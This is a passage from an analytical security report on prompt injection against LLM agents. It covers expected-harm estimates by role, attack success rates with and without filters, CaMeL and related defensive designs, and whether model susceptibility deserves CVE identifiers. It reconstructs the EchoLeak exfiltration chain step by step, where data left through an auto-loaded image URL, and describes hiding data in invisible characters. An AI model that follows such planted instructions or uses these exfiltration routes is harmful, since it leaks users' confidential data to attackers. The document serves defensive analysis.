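The trifecta is useful because removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, however good the attacker's wording is. But many other harms don't require all three:

- An assistant that tidies a shared folder could delete the folder because a planted file told it to, and no data would leave the company.
- A CV screener that recommends the wrong applicant needs no way to send data out, because the recommendation is itself the harm.
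- In the Azure DevOps case, the agent could have started the payments release without reading anything confidential.

Injections on the public web support the same conclusion. Khodayari and colleagues found 157 that contained commands, some of them to delete files or database tables, and 13 that sought secrets. The trifecta is still important, because theft may be more common in private channels and a successful theft can be very expensive.

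It also doesn't refute Willison, who was writing about stolen data. But a system isn't safe just because it lacks one of his three conditions. Anthropic's broader test treats any agent that can read private data and act for the user as exposed. That covers the tidying assistant but arguably not the CV screener, which only writes a score. To cover every harm, an integrator has to ask what an attacker could gain from each thing the component can do or write, including through people who believe what it writes and act on it.

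### One component in four roles

Suppose the furniture company uses the same component in four roles, and the component follows 1% of hostile items in each. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Role | Hostile items a year (A) | Successes at 1% | Damage per success (H) | Share prevented or reversed (c) | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | 1,000 | 10 | $50 | 50% | $250 |
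| CV screener | 400 | 4 | $2,000 | 10% | $7,200 |
| Mail assistant | 300 | 3 | $10,000 | 10% | $27,000 |
| Coding agent with deployment credentials | 5 | 0.05 | $2,000,000 | 50% | $50,000 |

The summariser reads the open web, so it is exposed to the most hostile text, but a bad summary usually wastes only a few minutes of somebody's time. The screener's mistakes are hard to catch because the company never meets the good applicants it turned away. The mail assistant can't retract a price list after sending it to a competitor. The coding agent can put software on the company's live servers, where a planted change could stop all sales, though engineers could use backups to reverse about half of the damage.

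The summariser has the most successful attacks of the four components and the coding agent the fewest, but ranking them by expected harm exactly reverses the order. A security team that only counted incidents would spend its time on the summariser, which has the lowest expected harm.

Small changes to a role can change the ranking. If the mail assistant could only write drafts, and staff caught 90% of the bad ones, its expected harm would fall from $27,000 to $3,000 and it would drop below the CV screener. If the coding agent met one hostile item a year instead of five, its expected harm would be $10,000, and the original mail assistant would come first. A better model that cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would divide every figure by ten and leave the order unchanged.

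The example probably understates the danger of the coding agent. The $50,000 is a yearly average for a company that loses a million dollars about once every twenty years. A company that could not survive that loss should give it more weight than the average suggests. The example also assumes an equal success rate, which is probably too low for the coding agent, because someone who stands to gain control of a company's servers has good reason to prepare. An attacker as well prepared as the stronger version of Shade, the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests, might succeed half the time. Five attempts a year would then cost the company $2.5 million on average.

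### When a low rate is still too high

The formula can also be turned around to find the highest tolerable success rate.

If the furniture company will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a year in each role, the component may follow up to 4% of hostile items as a summariser, 0.14% as a CV screener, 0.04% as a mail assistant and 0.02% as a coding agent. A component that follows 1% is therefore good enough as a summariser but fifty times too susceptible as a coding agent. Willison makes a similar point about filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. By the rule for clean tests, demonstrating a rate as low as 0.02% would take about 15,000 scenarios without a single successful attack.

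A maker has to think about scale differently because its component works in many host systems at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If an attacker emails a million people whose assistants all use one component, and 0.1% of the attempts succeed, the attacker gets into 1,000 mailboxes for little more than the cost of one email, even though each person's risk is small.

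The average also doesn't show how the failures cluster. Suppose an attacker sends each mailing to a million people. If every assistant has its own independent 0.1% chance of failing, nearly every mailing will catch about 1,000 people. If instead one wording in a thousand works on every assistant, about 999 mailings in 1,000 will do nothing and the other will catch all million people. The expected number of victims is the same, but recovery is easier in the first case because the maker gets early reports and can respond. In the second, the damage may be complete before anyone complains. Real attacks fall somewhere in between, since a wording that works once often works again, though not always.

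### When several models share the work

A product named after one model may use several. Anthropic's filters for hacking and biology can pass a request for Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model to answer. In the coding tests with the stronger Shade, the filters rerouted about 64% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts, all through Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none led to a successful attack.

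The overall rate is therefore an average of two very different ones:

0.64 × (rate for Opus 4.8) + 0.36 × 0 ≈ 0.57

This puts the rate for Opus 4.8 at roughly 89%. A customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would mostly have gotten Opus 4.8's resistance instead. The filters are meant to stop people from misusing a powerful model, but here they also determined which model read the attacker's text.

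However, the comparison between the two models is not fair. The filters reroute requests that look like hacking, and the most dangerous planted commands may look that way more often than the rest, so Fable 5.1 may have been left with attacks that were easier to resist. To find out, a tester would have to give Fable 5.1 the rerouted requests too, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep the filters on.

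Other tests gave mixed results. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, rerouting made no visible difference. One of 1,653 rerouted runs failed (0.06%), as did four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled directly (0.07%). In the browser test without added safeguards, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about one in six attempts against Opus 4.8 and fewer than one in a hundred against Fable 5.1. Anthropic's testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, which may be why they worked better against the closely related Opus 4.8. Eight of the 29 succeeded against Fable 5.1, so it isn't immune, despite its clean result in the coding test.

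An older model is not always more susceptible to prompt injection, but an integrator needs an attack success rate for every model that a request can reach. An attacker might also exploit the routing. If text that looks like hacking sends a request to a more susceptible model, the attacker could add such text to the planted instruction so that this model reads it.

#### Subagents

An agent can hand parts of a job to other models, known as subagents. Integrators often use cheaper models for bulk reading, so the most susceptible model in the system may read the most untrusted text. If that model has its own tools, an attacker can misuse them without compromising any other model.

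If the subagent has no tools, the attacker's instruction has to pass through its report to the main model. This can make an attack harder or easier. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the main model follows 1% of the planted instructions it reads in leaflets, but 20% of those it reads in a subagent's report, because it treats such reports as reliable. If the subagent passes on half of the instructions, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, ten times as often as when the main model reads the leaflet itself. If the subagent passes on only 2%, the attack succeeds 0.4% of the time, less often than the 1% without a subagent.

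The first case can occur without the subagent obeying any instruction. An accurate summary of a leaflet may well mention that it asks readers to send their address list somewhere. In the main model's context window, that sentence is no longer connected to the contractor and reads like a colleague's report. Ye and colleagues found that style can matter more to a model than the label on the text. Testing each model separately would not detect this problem, so the integrator has to plant instructions where outside text enters and check what the last model does.

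#### Shared memory

Memory lets one injection affect many later jobs. Constantin's article lists poisoned memory among the attacks on agents that researchers published within ten days in July 2026. If Ana's assistant saves a planted instruction from an email in its notes and reads those notes at the start of every job, that email can cause a failure in each job. Over 500 jobs, the formula counts it as 500 hostile items, which at a 1% chance of failure per job would mean five failures on average.

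Recovery is also harder, because deleting the supplier's email leaves the note in place, and an investigator who looks only at what the assistant read on the day it misbehaved may not find the cause. If the whole company shares the notes, an instruction that arrived through Ana's inbox can reach the assistant of a finance manager who can make payments. The effect is the same as in the Azure DevOps case, where the attacker gained the permissions of whoever used the agent next.

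### The component without a role

One could argue that prompt injection has no severity until a component is given a role. On this view, a model on a disconnected computer harms nobody, whatever instructions it follows, so the problem lies entirely in the systems that people build around it. Microsoft comes close to this view in its account of an attack that redirects an analyst's agent by changing a tool's description. The analyst's company had approved the tool, the analyst had permission to see the data, and the data went to a server on the approved list. Microsoft concludes that the vulnerability "is not in any single system" but in the trust boundary between them.

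The objection is correct about the final figure, because nobody can fill in A, H and c for a model in isolation. A maker that labelled its component "medium severity" would be guessing about its customers' systems. But the component still contributes the fourth factor, s, which those customers have reason to want to know. If s were zero, the expected harm would be zero in every row of the table, and Microsoft's attack would fail even though the boundary was badly drawn.

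Makers also know a lot about the roles their customers have in mind. Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browsing separately, and sells products for all three. A maker can therefore work out a severity for an example role if it describes the role in enough detail. For a coding agent in a sealed test environment, the severity might be low. If an integrator gave that agent deployment credentials and the attackers were no better, the integrator could keep the maker's value for s. However, the integrator would have to replace the values for the damage per success and the share that people can reverse.

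## What the surrounding system can contain

An integrator can't retrain the model it buys, but it can build protections around the model. Some protections, such as a filter that looks for suspicious text in emails, make a planted instruction less likely to succeed. Others limit the damage a successful instruction can do. If the furniture company's assistant has no permission to send messages, it can't send the price list to a competitor, however cleverly the competitor words the instruction. In the formula for expected harm, the filter lowers s, the share of hostile items that succeed, and the missing permission lowers H, the damage per success.

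A better attacker can undo much of a filter's benefit, but the missing permission works equally well against everyone.

### Filters and classifiers

Anthropic uses filters, which it calls probes, to inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier also examines the model's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode, the default setting in Claude Code, uses both.

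By the time a harmful tool call reaches the classifier, the attacker has already fooled the model. The classifier can also misclassify the call, so it reduces the chance of harm but can't rule it out.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report these attack success rates per attempt, all with thinking switched on:

| Test | Model | Safeguards tested | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Filters and classifier | 31.5% | 0.08% |
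| Browser | Opus 5 | Filters and classifier | 3.70% | 0% |
| Coding, original Shade | Opus 4.8 | Filters | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Computer use, Shade | Opus 4.8 | Filters | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Opus 5 | Filters | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | Sonnet 5 | Filters | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In the browser test, with both safeguards on, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5. The comparison overstates what auto mode adds for some customers. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always has the filters on, so no Cowork customer would have faced the 31.5% rate.

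Filters alone did much less. They cut successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use, perhaps because a computer-use agent sees much of the text as images. Against the stronger Shade, filters cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 by four fifths, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

The version of a filter matters too. In older browser tests by Anthropic, the original safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. An integrator therefore learns very little from the fact that a product has safeguards against prompt injection.

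### Do the filter and the classifier fail independently?

Anthropic says that the filters and the classifier "fail independently" because the filters act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions. An attack does have to get past both, but they are statistically independent only if an attack that gets past the filters is no more likely than any other to get past the classifier. If that were true and each missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% (5% × 5%) would get past both.

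In the Opus 4.8 browser test, the attack success rate with both safeguards was about 0.25% of the rate without them. Two independent safeguards that each miss 5% would produce that result, but so would a classifier that misses 0.25% and a filter that contributes nothing. Anthropic gives no browser figure for either safeguard alone, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The 0.25% is also a rough estimate because it rests on a single successful attack.

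The coding results give some reason for doubt. If a filter's mistakes had nothing to do with the model's, the filter should miss a similar share of the attacks that work on each model. Against the stronger Shade, the success rate with filters was 20% of the original rate for Opus 5, but 81% for Sonnet 5. One explanation is that only the subtler attacks fool Sonnet 5, and the filters have trouble with those as well. (Another is that Shade wrote different attacks for the two models.)

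This comparison concerns the model and the filter, but a filter and a classifier could easily share a weakness too. Suppose a supplier's email presents the price list as a required attachment to any delivery confirmation. The email doesn't look like an attack, and the assistant's resulting tool call looks like ordinary business. An integrator should therefore rely on a rate measured for the whole combination, preferably against an attacker who could practise on both safeguards at once, rather than multiply the safeguards' separate rates.

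### What filters cost

A filter can also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defence, tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. The newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time, a higher rate than that of the fixed attacks with no filter.

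Some defences make a model ignore text that it should have processed. Ana needs her summary of a supplier's email to include "please confirm by noon", even though that is an instruction. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested four defences, and all of them improved security but made models ignore more text. One, DefensiveTokens, raised the share of texts that a small Llama model ignored by 46 percentage points. With this defence, the model correctly processed as data 26.8% of the injections that had previously hijacked it, and ignored 60.3%. A test that counted only successful attacks would not distinguish between these two outcomes.

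### Checks in ordinary code

Filters and classifiers are usually models themselves, so an attacker can try to fool them, whereas a fixed rule in ordinary code doesn't interpret the attacker's argument.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from the models and revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail used application code to check each response before it reached the user, and no secrets got through in 15,000 attacks.

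A program can easily guard a known secret, such as a password, by searching each response for the exact text. The furniture company could block its bank details in the same way. It would have more trouble blocking a sentence that tells a competitor the new oak table will cost a tenth less than the old one.

### Designs that separate planning from reading

An integrator can also arrange the system so that outside text never reaches the part that decides what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

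| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Steer the choice among permitted actions, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
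| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text and stores its answers under names that the planner can use but not open | Change the stored answers |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and, for reading, models without tools | Change the text that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has turned the prompt into a request | Influence that request |

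Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the system is used for. In a map-reduce CV screener, an instruction planted in one CV can't affect another applicant or leak anyone's data, but it can still achieve the applicant's goal of being recommended.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), is an example of code-then-execute that also checks where each piece of data may go. For Ana's request to answer the timber supplier's question about Thursday's delivery, a simplified version would work like this:

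1. A planning model reads Ana's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or files. It writes a short program:

```
email    = find_email(from = "timber supplier")
question = read("What does the sender ask about Thursday?", email)
files    = search_files(question)
reply    = read("Answer the question from these files", question, files)
send(reply, to = registered_address("timber supplier"))
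```

2. Ordinary code runs the program line by line. At each `read`, it calls a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.

3. The code keeps a record of where every value came from. It knows, for example, that the reply draws on both the supplier's email and the company's files.

4. Before each tool call, the code compares that record with the company's policy. The policy might allow the warehouse timetable to go to suppliers but keep price lists inside the company.

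Suppose the supplier's email also contains an instruction to forward Ana's recent messages to a stranger. The planning model never receives that instruction. The second model might try to follow it, but that model has no tools, and no line of the program forwards messages.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The supplier can't add a step to the program but can influence the values in it. If the email leads the second model to interpret the question as one about wholesale prices, the program will search the files for prices and put them in the reply. Because the planner intended every step, only the policy can stop the message, and only if somebody has labelled the price list as internal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack on a mail assistant, in which a hidden instruction makes the assistant look up confidential material and conceal it in a legitimate reply as invisible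 characters.

CaMeL also doesn't check whether a permitted reply is true, so a planted sentence could still make the assistant give the wrong closing time. It treats everything in Ana's request as trusted, including a stranger's contract that she pastes in.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If Ana says, "Do what Maria asks in her last message," the planner has to write the program before the system reads Maria's message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a mail assistant will very rarely need to base its sequence of actions on untrusted text. That is plausible for replies and summaries, but less so for an assistant that people expect to handle whatever arrives.

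#### What it does to task completion

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent on a set of generated attacks. With GPT-4o mini, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 70% to 32.5%. With a Llama model, attack success fell from 25% to 2.5% and task completion from 35% to 25%. The remaining successes are consistent with CaMeL's guarantee, since an attack can still succeed by changing only a value.

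A filter in the same test kept GPT-4o mini's task completion higher, at 75%, with attacks succeeding 12.5% of the time. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases per set-up, so the difference between 5% and 12.5% may be only three attacks. GPT-4o mini is also a small, old model, and a stronger planner would probably write better programs. Still, an integrator that adopts CaMeL should expect to lose some completed tasks and measure how many on its own jobs.

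### Two rules for the mail assistant

An integrator can reduce the possible damage with simpler rules about what an agent may combine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must work under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule extends the lethal trifecta because the rule's third property includes changes such as deleting a folder, as well as sending data out.

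Ana's assistant has all three properties, and removing any one of them makes it less useful. If it reads only emails from trusted senders, Ana has to deal with every new supplier herself, and an attacker may still get in through a trusted sender's account. If it loses access to the company's files and old emails, it can acknowledge the supplier's question but not look up the answer. The third option is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after Ana's approval. A list of trusted recipients doesn't help much here, because a dishonest supplier would be on it. The company would therefore do best to require approval, although the assistant then can't send replies while Ana is away from her desk.

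The Rule of Two has gaps. It allows an agent to read strangers' text and edit a company's public web pages, unless the company counts those pages as a sensitive system. Meta also says the rule doesn't cover consequences it considers less serious, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. A manipulated CV score might fall into that category, though rejected applicants would consider it serious.

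#### Dropping to the author's privileges

Under a stricter rule, when a model reads a text, its privileges drop to those of whoever wrote it. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent would have lost access to the payments project as soon as it read the attacker's comment, because the attacker had no access to that project. Kenneth Biba described a similar policy for ordinary programs in the 1970s, under which a program that reads less trustworthy data can no longer alter more trustworthy data.

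The rule severely limits Ana's assistant. After it opens the supplier's email, it can do only what the supplier could do, so it can't send messages as Ana or search the company's files, even to answer the question in the email.

The company could restore part of the job by creating a folder of facts that any supplier may know, such as warehouse hours and holiday closures. The assistant could search this folder after reading the email and leave a draft for Ana to send. A planted instruction could then extract only those facts. The assistant could no longer answer questions about anything else, such as an unpaid invoice.

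The host system also has to track who wrote each text. This is easy for an email from one person but hard for a forwarded thread or the contractor's leaflet, which a colleague saved in the shared folder. If the system treats the colleague as the leaflet's author, the contractor gains an employee's privileges. When the assistant starts its next job with full privileges restored, it must not carry over notes from the supplier's email.

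### Asking a person

When an agent needs more power than the rules allow, the usual approach is to ask a person to approve the action. This works better for mail than for many other jobs, because Ana knows what she asked for and can read a two-line reply in seconds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that approval is harder through a voice interface, and that people without technical training can't judge many of the commands an agent runs on a computer.

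They also warn against skipping approval for messages to colleagues. Requiring approval only for outside messages would prevent an attacker from receiving stolen data, but the assistant could still ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

However carefully Ana checks a reply before approving it, she can't see data that an attack has hidden in invisible characters. Ordinary code can remove such characters before the reply goes out. An attacker could also hide information in the choice of words, which is much harder to catch.

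The reviewer's attention is probably the weakest point. In the earlier example, hostile emails fooled the mail assistant three times a year. If Ana approves 40 messages on each of 250 working days, she will see about 3,300 good drafts for every bad one, so the earlier assumption that staff catch 90% of bad drafts looks optimistic. Beurer-Kellner et al. and Meta both warn that people may approve unsafe actions out of fatigue or habit. The company could ask for approval only when a message goes to a new address or includes an internal file, so that requests are rare enough for Ana to read each one.

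According to *ASPI* (2026), agents become more vulnerable to prompt injection when they stop to ask the user to clarify an ambiguous task. Two added defences reduced this vulnerability but didn't remove it. In one clarification setting, attacks on Gemini 3 Flash still succeeded 27.0% of the time with one defence and 23.9% with the other. Clarifying a task is different from approving an action, but an integrator that adds either kind of pause should test whether attackers can exploit it.

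### Defences that backfire

Some added defences may do harm. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, gave small open models banking tasks and planted instructions in the data. They tried six common defences, including a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, a keyword filter and a second model acting as a judge. They tested each set-up on 576 scenarios.

| Model | Hijacked with no defence | Range with the six defences |
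|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 97.40% | 98.44–100% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 81.94% | 82.99–88.72% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.65% | 99.13–99.83% |

All six defences raised the rate for both Qwen models. Spotlighting, which had worked well in Microsoft's tests on GPT-3.5, had the worst result on Qwen-3-14B. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the defences distract the model. For instance, a warning about hidden instructions might draw a weak model's attention to them.

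However, the evidence that the defences made models easier to hijack is weak. On Qwen-3-14B, the smallest increase was 6 extra hijacks in 576 scenarios, which could easily be chance, and the largest was 39, which probably isn't. A keyword filter has no obvious way to make a model more likely to follow injected instructions, so some of the increases may reflect ordinary variation between runs. The other two models were already so easy to hijack that the defences could hardly make them worse. The results still show that all six defences failed to protect these models, and that an integrator shouldn't assume that an extra safeguard can do no harm.

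Anthropic's filters against hacking pass many of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in both the original Shade test and the stronger one came through Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### What a maker can promise and what it can't

Customers who reach a commercial model only over the internet can't build protections that depend on its internals, but the maker can supply them. Zhu and colleagues tested one such protection, a detector that reads a model's internal numbers as outside text arrives. For Qwen3-8B, it caught 97.39% of hijacks and raised a false alarm in 5% of normal runs. They trained and tested it on the same kinds of attack, so it may do worse on new ones.

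A maker can promise that its filters and classifiers run in a named product and report how often attacks got past them in a specified test. It can't honestly promise that future attackers will do no better, as the results with the stronger Shade showed. An integrator also has to check that the promise covers its own system, since the near-zero success rates for browser attacks are for auto mode in Anthropic's products.

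Only the integrator can decide which files the assistant may open, which addresses it may write to, when Ana must approve a message and how to undo a mistake. The integrator can also encourage users to make narrower requests. In banking tasks from *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the request. A button labelled "answer this delivery question" could therefore be safer than an empty box where Ana types "deal with my inbox".

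A maker could sell a complete system like CaMeL and guarantee that its code enforces whatever policy the customer writes. A furniture company that bought it would still have to write that policy, because the maker cannot know that the company's suppliers are allowed to see the warehouse timetable but not the price list.

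## Whether susceptibility is a known vulnerability

Before the furniture company's IT department buys a model, it will probably ask the maker which known vulnerabilities the product has. People in the industry know that models sometimes follow planted instructions, and no maker can fully prevent this. Security specialists still disagree about whether the maker should list it as a known vulnerability, because the usual systems for tracking flaws work best for flaws that have a specific location and can be repaired.

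### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit and accepted limitation

Security engineers have separate terms for several things that most people would just call a security problem.

| Term | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A kind of flaw that can make products vulnerable | The model can't reliably tell Ana's instructions from a supplier's |
| Vulnerability | An exploitable instance of a weakness in a particular product | A supplier's email can make the assistant send out the price list |
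| Exploit | The means of using a vulnerability | The email that does it |
| Accepted limitation | A known flaw that the responsible party has decided to live with | The company knows that a planted sentence may distort a summary, and uses the assistant anyway |

Susceptibility is clearly a weakness, and an assistant that an outsider can use to steal has a vulnerability. The model by itself is harder to classify. The most widely used definition comes from the CVE Program, which catalogues software flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model by itself does not meet that part of the definition, because its output has no effect until a host system acts on it. But the definition also covers behaviour that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit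 security policy". OpenAI has an explicit policy that tool outputs carry no authority, so a model that obeys instructions planted in an email arguably meets this part.

Calling susceptibility an accepted limitation doesn't settle whether it is a vulnerability either, because acceptance is a decision about a flaw. That decision makes sense only for the party that will suffer the harm, so it is up to the furniture company, not the model's maker, to decide whether to accept the risk to its price list.

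### What CWE, CVE, CVSS and VEX are for

The American non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of weakness, and added an entry for prompt injection in November 2024. The entry, *CWE-1427*, describes the consequences as "entirely contextual, depending on the system that the model is integrated into". It deals mainly with applications that build prompts carelessly, and MITRE notes that indirect injection may need a different category. Some of the advice is too optimistic. MITRE rates removing misleading input as highly effective, which is true for a form that accepts only a product number but not for an assistant that has to read email.

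The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. It authorises several kinds of organisation to assign identifiers, including suppliers, who usually do so for their own products. An identifier does not indicate how urgently a flaw needs fixing. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made a similar point, according to notes from a July 2026 forum, that a CVE record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first (CVE Program, 2026).

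CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. A supplier normally publishes a Base score, which customers can adjust for their own circumstances.

VEX, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a format in which a supplier states whether a flaw affects its product. This is most useful for flaws in shared components. In 2021, for example, a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, logging software inside thousands of products. *VEX Use Cases* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a company whose product contains Log4j but is not affected, because the company removed the vulnerable part before shipping. A VEX statement spares that company's customers from investigating for themselves.

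### EchoLeak

The best-known prompt injection with a CVE identifier is EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot can read a user's emails and the company files that the user can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which Aim Labs developed in January 2025:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text appears to address a person, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
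2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the instructions in the email.
3. The model puts confidential data into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses one way of writing them.
4. The address is formatted as an image, which the employee's app loads automatically. Nobody has to click.
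5. The app refuses images from unapproved sites. However, a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list will fetch other addresses on request, so the data reaches the attacker through Microsoft's own service.

The model's mistake was to follow instructions in the email. The rest of the attack depended on gaps in the software around the model, which Microsoft closed with ordinary engineering on its own servers by May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft published the flaw in June and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

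#### Who received the identifier

Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to Microsoft 365 Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the record, lists no version number or language model. A tag in the record marks the product as available only as a hosted service, so customers have no installed copy to check.

The record is filed under CWE-74, a general category for injection flaws. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, still listed it under CWE-77, for command injection. Prompt injection has its own category, CWE-1427, under which GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists 19 flaws. Because the record is filed elsewhere, a security team that searched for prompt injection by category would miss the most famous case.

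#### How Microsoft and NVD scored it

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a Base score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that an attacker needed no account and no help from the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was serious.

Microsoft and NVD disagreed about two other metrics. Microsoft recorded some harm to integrity (unauthorised changes to data), while NVD recorded none. Microsoft also recorded a "changed" scope, meaning that a flaw in one component harms something that a different security authority controls. Under the CVSS formula, scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points between the scores, and integrity for the other 0.7. Most of the gap therefore depends on whether Copilot and the files it reads count as one system or two. Either answer is defensible for an assistant that reads everything its user can read.

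#### What stayed in the model

Reddy and Gujral describe two of Microsoft's changes. Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Neither change makes a model less likely to follow an instruction it reads. A company that had built its own email assistant on the same model would not have benefited from these changes, and it would have found no advice in the CVE record to check for a similar problem.

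Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares it with ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent look for sensitive data in the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own network might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in August 2025, about three months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

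### The case against tracking susceptibility in models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that susceptibility to hostile input is something to design around. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, proposes two questions for anyone who wants to assign a CVE identifier to a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
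- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. In its view, a model that follows hostile text is producing output as designed, and the fault lies with the application that exposed the model. It compares this to SQL injection, where the application is at fault and the database works correctly. The one exception it considers is a model deliberately poisoned during training, because the poisoned file is distinct and users can identify and replace it.

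The CVE Program's AI working group leans toward the same view. It drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers, with prompt injection as one of the main subjects. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

The comparison with SQL injection is the weakest part of NVIDIA's case. A programmer who doesn't use parameterised queries is clearly at fault, but language models offer no equivalent safeguard. Makers also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text and advertise the results, so it is odd to call it normal operation when a model follows such instructions.

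NVIDIA's argument about usefulness is much stronger. If the CVE Program assigned one identifier to language models' tendency to follow planted instructions, the entry would apply equally to every product containing a model, whether that model resists almost all such instructions or almost none. No update would remove the flaw, and security teams would soon learn to ignore the entry.

### The reply that untracked flaws get lost

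Companies organise much of their security work around identifiers. Scanners compare installed software with lists of CVEs, managers set deadlines for closing them, and buyers ask suppliers which ones are still open. All three routines can miss a flaw that has no identifier. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that the lack of identifiers for AI-specific problems slows the cycle from discovery to fix. Zafran sells security software and so has an interest in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If the furniture company's purchasing form has a box for open CVEs, a model's maker can truthfully write "none", and the company might not ask anything further.

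A CVE identifier alone isn't enough. The security company Expel tracks 50 CVEs associated with Claude, and Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* reports that scanning technology covers only 44% of them. Expel highlights three, each of which is fixed by updating Claude Code, the program around the model. Installing the latest version could therefore fix all three without making the model any more resistant to prompt injection.

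The reply shows that buyers need to hear about susceptibility in a form their procedures can handle, but not that a CVE record is the right form. A CVE record marks products as affected, unaffected or unknown, and has no standard field for the share of attacks that succeed. That share varied widely between models in the public competition, and a buyer choosing a model needs to know about those differences.

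### What the CVE rules imply in 2026

The current CVE rules, which took effect on August 25, 2026, support parts of both positions.

Three provisions favour tracking susceptibility. Organisations that assign identifiers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. They should assign an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so NVIDIA's premise that CVEs are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" is too narrow. They should also disclose a flaw that requires "action or risk assessment by parties other than the CNA or Supplier", which fairly describes what susceptibility requires of integrators.

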